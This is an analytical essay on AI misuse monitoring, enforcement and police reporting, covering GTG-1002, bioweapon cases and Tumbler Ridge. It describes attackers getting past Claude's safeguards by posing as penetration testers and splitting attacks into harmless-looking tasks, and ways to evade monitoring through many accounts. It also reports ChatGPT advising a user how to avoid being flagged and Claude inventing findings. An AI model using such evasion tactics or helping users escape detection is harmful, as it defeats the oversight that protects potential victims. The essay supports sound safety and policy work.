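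A busy account may contain thousands of long exchanges, which makes it hard for a reviewer to judge the account as a whole. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes Anthropic's solution, which is to have Claude summarise the exchanges in two steps. The company had just given Claude the ability to operate a computer and worried about harms that no single exchange would reveal. For example, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

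In the first step, a model compresses each exchange, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result. In the second step, a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns the user to a harm tier and cites particular exchanges as evidence. A human reviewer reads the reports that suggest a violation, then checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.

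The method can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic gives the model a specification of what to look for and also tells it to report anything else overtly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the specification didn't explicitly cover.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-step summaries with the original exchanges. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine whether harm had occurred. The reports on whole accounts are harder to check, and Sumers and colleagues say only that they were highly reliable in practice. Reviewers opened the underlying exchanges when a report suggested a violation, so they were more likely to notice false alarms than violators whose reports looked innocent. Apart from known testers, the worst behaviour the system had found was some advertising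 spam, so the results are also weak evidence of how it would handle somebody hiding a weapons project. Sumers and colleagues said Anthropic was extending the method to cyber and CBRN misuse.

A second Anthropic system, Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations"), looks across many users instead of examining one in depth. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from Clio's output, explains its main steps. A model writes a short description of what each user asked for, leaving out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions, discards groups with too few conversations or users (for example, fewer than 50 conversations) and summarises the rest. Another model then grades each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

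Clio is useful for detecting when many people start doing something new, but it is poorly suited to finding the rarest and worst misuse, because its privacy step discards small groups. One person working on a pathogen would probably end up in a discarded group or go unnoticed in a large group of ordinary virology questions. Sumers and colleagues present Clio and the account summaries as complementary for roughly this reason, since the summaries can single out one user.

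When reviewers find something serious, Anthropic's threat intelligence team takes over. Its investigators try to find out who is behind an account, which other accounts the same people control and what they are trying to achieve. They also exchange information with other companies, which matters because one developer sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that attackers rarely use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages.

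The last step is to use what investigators learned to improve detection. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, which it found through automated safeguards and investigations. After analysing these accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the most dangerous users and extended its probes to cover the behaviour that had distinguished them. The next user who behaves the same way should therefore trigger a flag sooner. This works well for common crimes such as fraud, where there are many past cases to learn from, but much less well for attempts at mass murder, which are very rare.

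### Why most flags are false

False alarms are the central problem of monitoring because real attempts at catastrophic misuse are rare. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that users have a billion conversations with a model, and that 100 of these are real attempts to get help with a mass-casualty weapon. A detector with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% examines all billion conversations. A second, more careful detector, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%, then examines the conversations the first one flagged.

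| | Real violations | Harmless conversations | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | About 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the first detector | 95 | About 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,500 |
| Still flagged after the second | About 86 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 118 |

Together the two detectors miss only about 14 of the 100 violations, but fewer than one in 100 of the remaining flags is real. The second detector is likely to do worse in practice, because the harmless conversations that the first detector wrongly flagged are the ones that look most like violations. If the second detector wrongly kept 10% of them instead of 1%, about 100,000 harmless conversations would remain flagged.

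The second stage reduces the flags to a number that people can review. At ten minutes a conversation, a million flags would take about 100 people working full-time for a year, whereas 10,000 would take one person about a year. But that person would see more than 100 harmless conversations for every real violation, and could be right over 99% of the time by dismissing everything, so it would be hard to stay alert.

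Human reviewers make mistakes too. If they recognised 90% of the real violations and mistook only 1% of the harmless conversations for violations, they would condemn about 77 violators and 100 innocent people. A developer that wants to sanction users fairly therefore needs more evidence than one conversation can provide, even after a person has read it.

Looking at whole accounts can supply that evidence. Each flag multiplies the odds that an account belongs to a violator by the ratio of the detector's recall to its false positive rate. For *n* flagged conversations, picked at random from the account,

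odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (recall ÷ false positive rate)ⁿ

The first detector's ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.001, or 950. Suppose that one account in ten million belongs to someone building a weapon, and that nearly all of that person's conversations are about it. If one conversation picked from an account triggers the detector, the chance that the owner is building a weapon is about 1 in 10,500. If two do, the chance is about 1 in 12, and if three do, it is about 99%.

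This calculation wrongly assumes that false alarms are independent. A virologist whose work triggers the detector on Monday will probably trigger it again on Tuesday, so counting flags would mostly identify biologists. The reviewer needs evidence that an honest job wouldn't explain, such as a false identity, a concealed location or a stated purpose that doesn't match the work. An attacker could also defeat the calculation by mixing a few dangerous questions into a large amount of ordinary use, because most conversations picked from the account would be harmless.

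### Whose conversations the developer can see

Monitoring requires records, and how much a developer has depends on how the user reaches the model. In its own apps, the developer can see the conversation and knows something about the account holder. Through the API, it sees the requests that a business customer's software sends but may know nothing about the person who typed them. Cloud platforms add another company between the developer and the user. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's cloud service makes some models available only to customers who instruct it to keep their data and share it with the model's developer. Customers can't use Claude Fable 5, for example, under the default setting.

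Anthropic keeps flagged material much longer than other data. When an automated system flags a conversation on a consumer or business account as a violation, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Keeping the scores longer lets the company recognise a pattern that develops over several years, but by then it may have deleted the conversations that would show whether the early flags were right.

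Customers with zero data retention are the hardest to monitor, since reviewers have nothing to read afterwards. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that this was too risky for its most capable models and began keeping all their inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, or longer if they were part of a safety investigation. The change applied wherever customers could use these models, including on other companies' clouds. Eligible customers could keep zero data retention for older models.

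Businesses objected strongly. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements and that they couldn't opt out. In August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring its most advanced models without keeping customers' inputs and outputs. Anthropic dropped its requirement the following month, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. It replaced the rule with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leaves storage and, by default, human review to the customer. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called the original rule an "unforced error", especially since OpenAI and other rivals had kept zero data retention.

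A developer that stops offering zero data retention may lose customers to one that still offers it, and that pressure led Anthropic to change its rule in less than three months. Leaving review to the customer would help little if the customer was a front for the people misusing the model.

Even complete records don't always show who is using an account. Anthropic found an account belonging to an unauthorised reseller, which served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A summary of that account would mix together all those customers' projects. Some groups also spread their work over many accounts so that none looks unusual. Anthropic's usage policy forbids both unauthorised resale and using multiple accounts to avoid detection, but investigators still have to work out which accounts belong together.

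### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-documented example of monitoring is Anthropic's detection of a hacking operation it calls GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for a group it has caught misusing AI. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

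The attackers got past Claude's training by pretending to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave these to several copies of Claude working together. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which included finding weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

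Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025, and says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, at several operations a second, too fast for a person typing. After detection, investigators spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as they found them. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, but some of the work continued over several days, and the attackers broke into several organisations before they were detected.

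Anthropic informed the authorities and the affected organisations where appropriate, and improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. These measures ended the group's use of Claude through the accounts Anthropic found, but didn't undo the intrusions. The evidence suggested that the attackers had already passed their access to some networks to other teams, who could use it without Claude.

Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account when it came out. They complained that it lacked indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own systems. They also questioned whether Claude had worked so independently, and suspected that the account also served as advertising for the model. The first complaint is fair, because the report lists no indicators. It also names no victims and doesn't set out the evidence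 for blaming China. Anthropic says it inferred Claude's share of the work from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but it doesn't show the calculation.

Anthropic's own findings also qualify the claim that Claude worked independently. Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented findings, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic partly answers the critics by including indicators for several newer hacking cases. It also claims that attackers of every kind it investigated, including lone individuals, now work the way GTG-1002 did.

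The GTG-1002 case is only modest evidence that monitoring would catch someone building a biological weapon, however much of the work Claude did. The group gave itself away through sustained activity at machine speed. A person planning experiments might ask a few dozen questions over several months, which is a normal pace for a graduate student.

### Biological misuse in the 2026 threat reports

The September report contains Anthropic's first detailed account of what it found when it looked for that kind of user. It gives five cases, including the scientists whose work the company said could support biological weapons development:

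- In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.
- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical.
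- A customer of the unauthorised reseller wrote a whole grant application with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour. It concerned orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The classifiers didn't block it, because the proposal was explicitly about weakening a virus.
- A researcher in a state-supported programme built a collection of venom molecules and a system for optimising them. The stated goal was new painkillers, but some of the molecules were candidates for causing paralysis.
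- Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme, and told Claude to keep the descriptions of them vague in progress reports.

In the first case, the block had already stopped the request, but the military connection worried Anthropic enough to investigate further. Its investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform had used a zero data retention service to hide the content, and its developer later sent sensitive biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the platform, but the operator returned within days. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

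In the two toxin cases, the classifier hardly interfered. Anthropic says this was intended, because the classifier is designed to stop novices from making known weapons, not to judge experts' work on new molecules. The company banned these accounts for evading its regional restrictions, so it didn't have to prove that anybody was developing a weapon, which would have been very difficult. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that users don't announce that they want to kill everybody, and that the cases are "incredibly nuanced".

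Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of states it considers adversarial. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. Searching a small group in which suspicious work is more common avoids much of the base-rate problem, but it works only if investigators choose the right group. This search would miss an attacker at a respected American laboratory, and it puts honest scientists in the targeted countries under more suspicion than anyone else.

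The report doesn't establish that any of the five researchers wanted a weapon. Anthropic calls them working scientists and says it isn't accusing them of intending harm. It withheld the names of their institutions, their countries and, in most cases, the precise agents and techniques. Those omissions protect people who may be innocent and avoid spreading dangerous information. They also prevent other scientists from judging whether the work was as worrying as Anthropic believes.

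Other omissions are harder to justify. Anthropic describes the cases as its most notable, not as a representative sample. It doesn't say how many biology accounts it flagged, how many it investigated and cleared, or how long each user was active before anyone noticed. Publishing those figures wouldn't help an attacker. Without them, readers can't tell whether the five cases mean that the company catches nearly everyone or only a small fraction. The seven kinds of misuse in the report don't include chemical weapons, although toxins, which are poisons, come close.

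OpenAI's 2026 reports deal largely with other crimes. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) lists romance scams, fake legal services, influence campaigns and state-linked harassment among the cases in the February edition. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes a covert influence operation whose members asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which revealed their methods to OpenAI. Earlier in the year, Google published a threat tracker on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic wrote in September that it knew of no private company that had previously published evidence of its platform's possible misuse for biological weapons. That statement would cover OpenAI and Google.

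A Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026, summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, found that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI's employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts and didn't tell the authorities.

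Many of the hundreds of people who asked about weapons were presumably curious, testing the model or writing fiction rather than trying to build a weapon, and a guide that looks easy to follow may still fail in a laboratory. But the Journal's findings suggest that OpenAI's monitoring detected a good deal of relevant activity, and that the public learned about it from journalists. The two companies also seem to have found different kinds of users. Those in OpenAI's cases asked openly about weapons, while those in Anthropic's were professionals whose requests looked like ordinary research. Anthropic argues that users who ask openly are often unsophisticated, which would mean that the users who are easiest to catch are often the least capable of doing harm.

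### The privacy objection

Most people whose conversations a monitoring system flags have done nothing wrong. In the invented example, reviewers would read about 10,000 harmless conversations to find 86 violations. Some of those harmless conversations would contain unpublished research, trade secrets or things that people would tell a chatbot but not their families. Storing conversations also creates the risk that they leak or that a court demands them.

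Summaries reduce how much people need to read but don't remove the privacy risk. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could survive every stage of the system, especially if the stages tend to make the same mistakes. It also warns that a summary might reveal something sensitive about a whole community without identifying anyone in it. Anthropic's summaries of individual accounts are more intrusive than Clio's because they are meant to identify a particular user. The company therefore restricts access to them as tightly as to the original conversations.

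Monitoring can reach people who never chose to use the developer's model. In its September report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude. As a result, Anthropic saw working passwords for several Chinese companies and surveillance footage that one user had loaded to study a single person's behaviour. The users believed they were using Moonshot's model and had no way of knowing that Anthropic would see their requests.

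The same report argues that AI companies can see threats that governments can't, and that researchers who use Claude inadvertently disclose secrets that are useful for defence. Anthropic presents this as a benefit, which it surely is when the secret is a weapons programme. But it means that a system for enforcing a contract also gathers intelligence. A foreign laboratory with a legitimate vaccine project could reasonably fear that an American company is reading its plans and may pass them to the US government.

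The developers reply that they limit what they collect and who can look at it. When Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule, it promised not to train models on the data or use it for anything except safety, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must follow confidentiality rules. Customers can't verify most of this.

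The developers' stronger argument is that some misuse can't be found without records. Anthropic concluded from its biological cases that safe access to its models in this field requires data retention and checks on users and their institutions. In the same month, it stopped requiring retention on its own servers. The two positions are compatible only if monitoring works nearly as well when customers hold the data, and Anthropic has not yet published evidence that it does.

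Keeping conversations for 30 days seems justified for the few models that might help with a pandemic weapon, provided that people read only what the automated stages flag. The case is much weaker for models that can't give such help, because users lose just as much privacy and there is little catastrophic misuse to prevent. Automated monitoring without storage, as OpenAI proposes, would be less intrusive, but it can detect only what its designers already know to look for. If investigators discover a new pattern of misuse in September, they can't search August's conversations for others who followed it unless those conversations were stored.

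## Sanctioning violators, telling the police and keeping banned users out

When reviewers conclude that an account has probably broken the rules, the developer can restrict or close it, tell the authorities, or both. A ban applies only to the account, so a dangerous user may open another one or switch to another company's model.

### Matching the sanction to the suspicion

Anthropic's policy allows it to warn users whom it merely suspects of a violation, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. The policy doesn't tie particular sanctions to particular offences, so the company chooses which to apply.

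A warning works for people who didn't know the rule or didn't expect anyone to enforce it. It is a poor response to a suspected attempt at mass murder, because the attacker learns that somebody is watching and can still use the account. Throttling, which limits how fast a user can send requests, would have slowed the GTG-1002 hackers, whose software made several requests a second, but it wouldn't slow someone working at an ordinary human pace.

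Partial limits are more useful in doubtful cases. When a researcher wanted help adapting bird flu to mammals, Anthropic's classifiers blocked the work on all but the company's weakest models. An honest scientist can tolerate this limit for a while, and it leaves an attacker with little help. Suspension is stricter but still reversible, so it suits the days when investigators are checking whether a user's employer and stated purpose are real. The developer should terminate the account once investigators have evidence that legitimate work wouldn't explain.

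OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately when it finds an offence that merits a ban. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Acting quickly is usually right, but closing an account also removes the developer's best way of seeing what the person is doing. Police sometimes keep watching a suspect for that reason. Waiting is riskier for an AI company, because each further answer might help the user's project. The company could instead leave the account open but withhold everything useful, keep the records and ask the police whether to let the user find out yet.

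Both companies let banned users appeal. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the appeal form opens only while the user is logged in to the banned account. Users of its consumer plans can still log in to export their data or delete the account. This is fair to customers banned by mistake, but it is a bad default for someone banned over weapons work, who could download a copy of everything the model had provided.

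### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the same period it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. It had banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026 edition).

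Anthropic doesn't explain the eightfold rise, which is weak evidence that more people were doing something dangerous. The company also bans people for signing up from unsupported countries or breaking its terms of service, and a single operation can run thousands of accounts. The count may also include more kinds of violation than before. In August 2025 Anthropic described enforcement against violations of its usage policy, and the 2026 editions add violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

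Reversals rose from about four per 100 appeals in the second half of 2024 to about 11 in the first half of 2026. For the earlier period, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) lists 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. Either Anthropic is making more mistakes or its reviewers have become more willing to correct them. The true number of mistaken bans is probably higher than 42,000, since an innocent user may find it easier to switch to ChatGPT than to appeal.

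None of these figures shows how many bans concerned weapons. The only violations that Anthropic counts separately on that page involve child sexual abuse. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports of these to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026 are a tiny share of the total, and the number banned over biological weapons may well be smaller still. If Anthropic published that number and the number of reversals, the public would learn much more about catastrophic misuse than it can from the 11.4 million figure. OpenAI's April 2026 description of its enforcement contains no count of bans.

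### When a developer tells the authorities

Anthropic promises in its policy to report child sexual abuse to the authorities. It can report other dangers, as it did with GTG-1002, but it has made no such promise about any of them, including weapons. OpenAI has a general standard, which is to notify law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The law mostly lets companies decide whether to tell the police. Canada's privacy legislation allows but does not require them to disclose personal information if they believe there is a risk of significant harm, according to Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. US federal law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material they find, and it permits the providers it covers to disclose a customer's messages in an emergency that threatens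 someone's life. The European Union's Digital Services Act is stricter and requires hosting services to inform the police promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens a person's life or safety. Anthropic accepts that the act covers certain features of Claude.ai, but it is less clear whether an ordinary conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

A false report can do serious damage. In 2004 emergency workers came to the home of Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, New York, after his wife died in her sleep. They noticed laboratory equipment and bacterial cultures, which he used in his art. Federal agents investigated him for bioterrorism, and prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he obtained the bacteria. A judge dismissed the case four years later. A biologist whom an AI company wrongly reported could face something similar, and investigators would also have a long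 record of conversations to search.

Reports also use up police time. If one in a thousand of Anthropic's bans had led to a report, the police would have received 11,400 reports in six months, or more than 60 a day. If officers kept finding that the people reported were novelists or bored teenagers, they would soon respond more slowly.

A simple calculation shows how these costs bear on the threshold. If *B* is the harm that a correct report prevents and *C* is the harm that a wrong one does, reporting is worthwhile when the chance that the suspicion is right exceeds

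C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose a correct report about a planned shooting does 100 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. The company should then report a user once the probability that they are planning an attack reaches about 1%. If an attack could kill a thousand times as many people, the threshold falls to about 0.001%. These numbers are invented, and the second threshold would be absurd in practice because the company would report some 100,000 innocent people for every attacker. The calculation treats the harm from each wrong report as fixed, but so many wrong reports would hide the correct one. The calculation still supports a lower threshold for mass-casualty weapons than for ordinary violence.

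OpenAI requires a risk to be imminent before it tells the police. But a weapons project may take years, so the danger isn't imminent until very near the end, although the police could do the most good near the beginning. This may help explain why OpenAI didn't tell the authorities about the hundreds of users it suspended for asking ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons. Reporting all of them would have been a mistake, since most were presumably harmless, but a test of imminence doesn't help pick out the few who deserved a closer look. For weapons of this kind, a developer could drop the requirement and ask only whether the intent is credible and the person has taken some real step.

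Such a report should also go to specialists, because a local police officer can't judge whether an experiment on a virus makes sense. In the United States, each FBI field office has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, who would be a better first contact than an emergency line. It is much harder to know whom to tell when the user works for a foreign government's programme.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

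The most severe public test of a decision not to report someone was a case of ordinary violence. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to DW, she killed her mother and stepbrother at home before going to the local secondary school. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that she killed five students and an educational assistant there. She wounded about 25 others.

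OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter from ChatGPT almost eight months before her attack in Canada. Systems that scan for misuse had detected her account in June 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Her messages included references to gun violence, and employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports. About a dozen people reviewed the activity and some of them wanted to alert the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI. The company instead closed the account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted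 about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account.

OpenAI gave two reasons for not telling the police. It had not identified "credible or imminent planning" in the conversations, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. It also told the Globe and Mail that reporting users too often could distress young people when officers turn up unannounced. Both are reasonable grounds for a high reporting threshold.

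They look weaker in light of a September article in the magazine Mother Jones. It reported that OpenAI had banned her first account because she discussed attacking a famous shopping mall, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. Naming a target doesn't prove that someone has a plan, and she never attacked the mall, but a test of credibility ought to pick up that sort of detail. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT advised her, on the second account, how to avoid being flagged again. In November it reported that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and advised her on improving it, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). OpenAI had not commented on either article when these news reports appeared. If the articles are accurate, the ban didn't stop her from getting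 help from ChatGPT, because she had a second account that OpenAI hadn't noticed.

### How OpenAI changed its threshold

Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that it would now refer the June 2025 account to the police. The threshold is still an imminent and credible risk, but reviewers allow that a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. OpenAI also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

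The letter said the new criteria were introduced "several months ago", which would put the change before the shooting. OpenAI didn't answer when Global News asked for the exact date. If so, OpenAI could have rechecked its recent bans for violence against the new criteria, which by the company's own account would have sent Van Rootselaar's name to the police while she was still alive. Rechecking old cases whenever a threshold changes would take little work, since reviewers have already identified them. The office of Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said in September that OpenAI had since reviewed past cases.

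Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

### The Canadian governments' response

Solomon summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa in February, and the justice minister threatened legislation. In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot covered by the bill would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. The law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this requirement as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is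 greater, with higher fines for the most serious offences.

The bill would require companies to be open about their thresholds for reporting people in a crisis, according to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026). This is a modest demand, since it would not oblige them to tell the police. OpenAI had already said in August 2025 that it might refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police, but the statement was so general that it gave outsiders little idea of how the company would treat an account like Van Rootselaar's. Publishing more detail would give attackers some idea of what to leave out, though anyone careful enough to study a reporting policy would probably avoid mentioning a planned murder anyway. The rule on crisis services could help a desperate teenager more than a police visit would, but it would do nothing to stop someone who is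 calmly planning an epidemic.

Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of September, when Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the current session (CityNews, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). DLA Piper expects that some provisions may take years to come into force even if the bill passes quickly, because the government still has to write the regulations that contain most of the detail.

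Some Canadian academics think Parliament should not go further. Michael Geist, an internet law specialist at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them, and that he sees no significant difference with chatbots. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, warned that mandatory reporting would add to the surveillance that already worries people. Geist's comparison is fair for privacy, but an email provider only carries a message, whereas a chatbot composes a reply and may help with the plan, which gives its developer more responsibility for what follows. A legal duty to report only credible preparations for mass killing would also intrude much less than a duty to report everything disturbing.

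In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in September, British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leadership overruled them. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that no court has tested this allegation. The province argues that one telephone call could have prevented the attack. OpenAI had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of claims by victims and their families, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, schools, mental health treatment and firearms regulation.

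The province's claim about the telephone call is plausible but hard to prove. Officers might have spoken to her and removed any guns from the house, or they might have found no grounds to act. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so a single visit in June might have had little effect by February.

OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the chat history. The Canadian Press reports that the company is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. The RCMP, however, says every company it sent a legal request has complied. The province's lawsuit now depends on a new government. Niki Sharma, the attorney general who brought it, left office after her party lost an election. In November she called on the incoming premier to continue the lawsuit.

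### What a shooting can show about rarer attacks

Nobody is publicly known to have been banned from a chatbot for seeking a biological weapon and later found to have used one. The best evidence of how a developer handles a potential mass killer therefore comes from the Tumbler Ridge shooting. That case involved the same steps that a suspected bioweapon project would: an automated flag, a human review, a decision about whether to tell the police, a ban and an attempt to return. The automated detection worked, and the failures came afterwards. The outcome is also known, which is true of almost no other banned account.

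A biological case would be harder. Van Rootselaar apparently wrote about violence openly, whereas the scientists in Anthropic's September report wrote about grants and experiments. Few police officers could interpret a virologist's notes, though they know what to do about a teenager with guns. However, reviewers might have months to gather evidence about a weapons project, compared with the few days they may have with a shooter, provided that they keep investigating after closing the account.

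People can also misjudge the case because they now know how it ended. In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers saw this account among an unknown number of other disturbing ones, most of which presumably belonged to people who never hurt anyone. To judge whether the old threshold was unreasonable, outsiders would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned that year and how many of their owners went on to commit violence. If OpenAI banned 20 such accounts, it should obviously have reported them all, but the choice was much harder if it banned 20,000.

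### Why banned users come back

Van Rootselaar's second account shows a general weakness in bans. As an invented example, suppose a weapons project needs 20 sessions with a model, and each session has a 30% chance of being detected and leading to a ban. On a single account, the chance that all 20 go undetected is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. On average, only two or three sessions get through before the ban.

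If the user opens a new account for every session and the developer can't link them, each detection stops only one session, and about 14 of the 20 sessions get through. The user could expect to complete all 20 with about 29 accounts by repeating the sessions that failed.

The second calculation is probably too favourable to the developer. A new account has no history for investigators to compare, so the chance of detection would fall below 30%. But half a dozen bans for similar requests would give investigators a pattern to search for. The outcome depends mostly on how well investigators can connect the accounts and how much money and effort the user needs to open each new one.

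Companies that copy models have shown that a determined group can obtain thousands of accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. By its count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages nearly 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts must have lasted a good while. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in making the copying look bad, but only Anthropic can count the accounts.

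Someone working on a weapon needs perhaps a few hundred good answers, which would take a tiny fraction of the 24,000 accounts and attract far less attention. Running that many accounts requires money and organisation, and a lone attacker has neither. Unauthorised resellers narrow that difference, because an individual can buy access from someone who already has the accounts.

Anthropic's policy forbids banned users from using another account and forbids others from giving them access. The company can therefore close a banned user's new account without waiting for another dangerous request, but it first has to recognise the person.

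### Identity checks

A developer that knows who its users are can ban people instead of accounts. In the invented example, the attacker would need 29 identities, which are harder to get than 29 email addresses. Anthropic already checks specialists who apply for looser safeguards, and in 2026 it began extending identity checks to ordinary customers.

Under privacy terms that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic may ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to verify their age or identity. Techzine reports that, depending on the method, Anthropic can store a scan of a user's government ID, a photo or video of them and a template of their facial geometry, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. The terms don't specify what would prompt a request or what happens to people who refuse. They don't apply to business customers, including those who use the API, so anyone who reaches Claude through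 a company's software or a reseller's account could avoid the check.

A developer that can't tell its users apart has to exclude all of them when a rule excludes some. In June, just after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Trump administration declared the company's most advanced models a security risk and banned access for all non-US users, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026). Anthropic couldn't immediately tell which users were American, so it withdrew both models from everybody.

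Anthropic may have written the July terms partly to bring the models back, as Techzine suggests, but the identity checks seem to be older than the ban. An anonymously posted copy of an Anthropic help page, Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), shows that the company was already rolling out identity verification "for a few use cases" in April. Techzine also mentions model copying, which shared accounts make easier.

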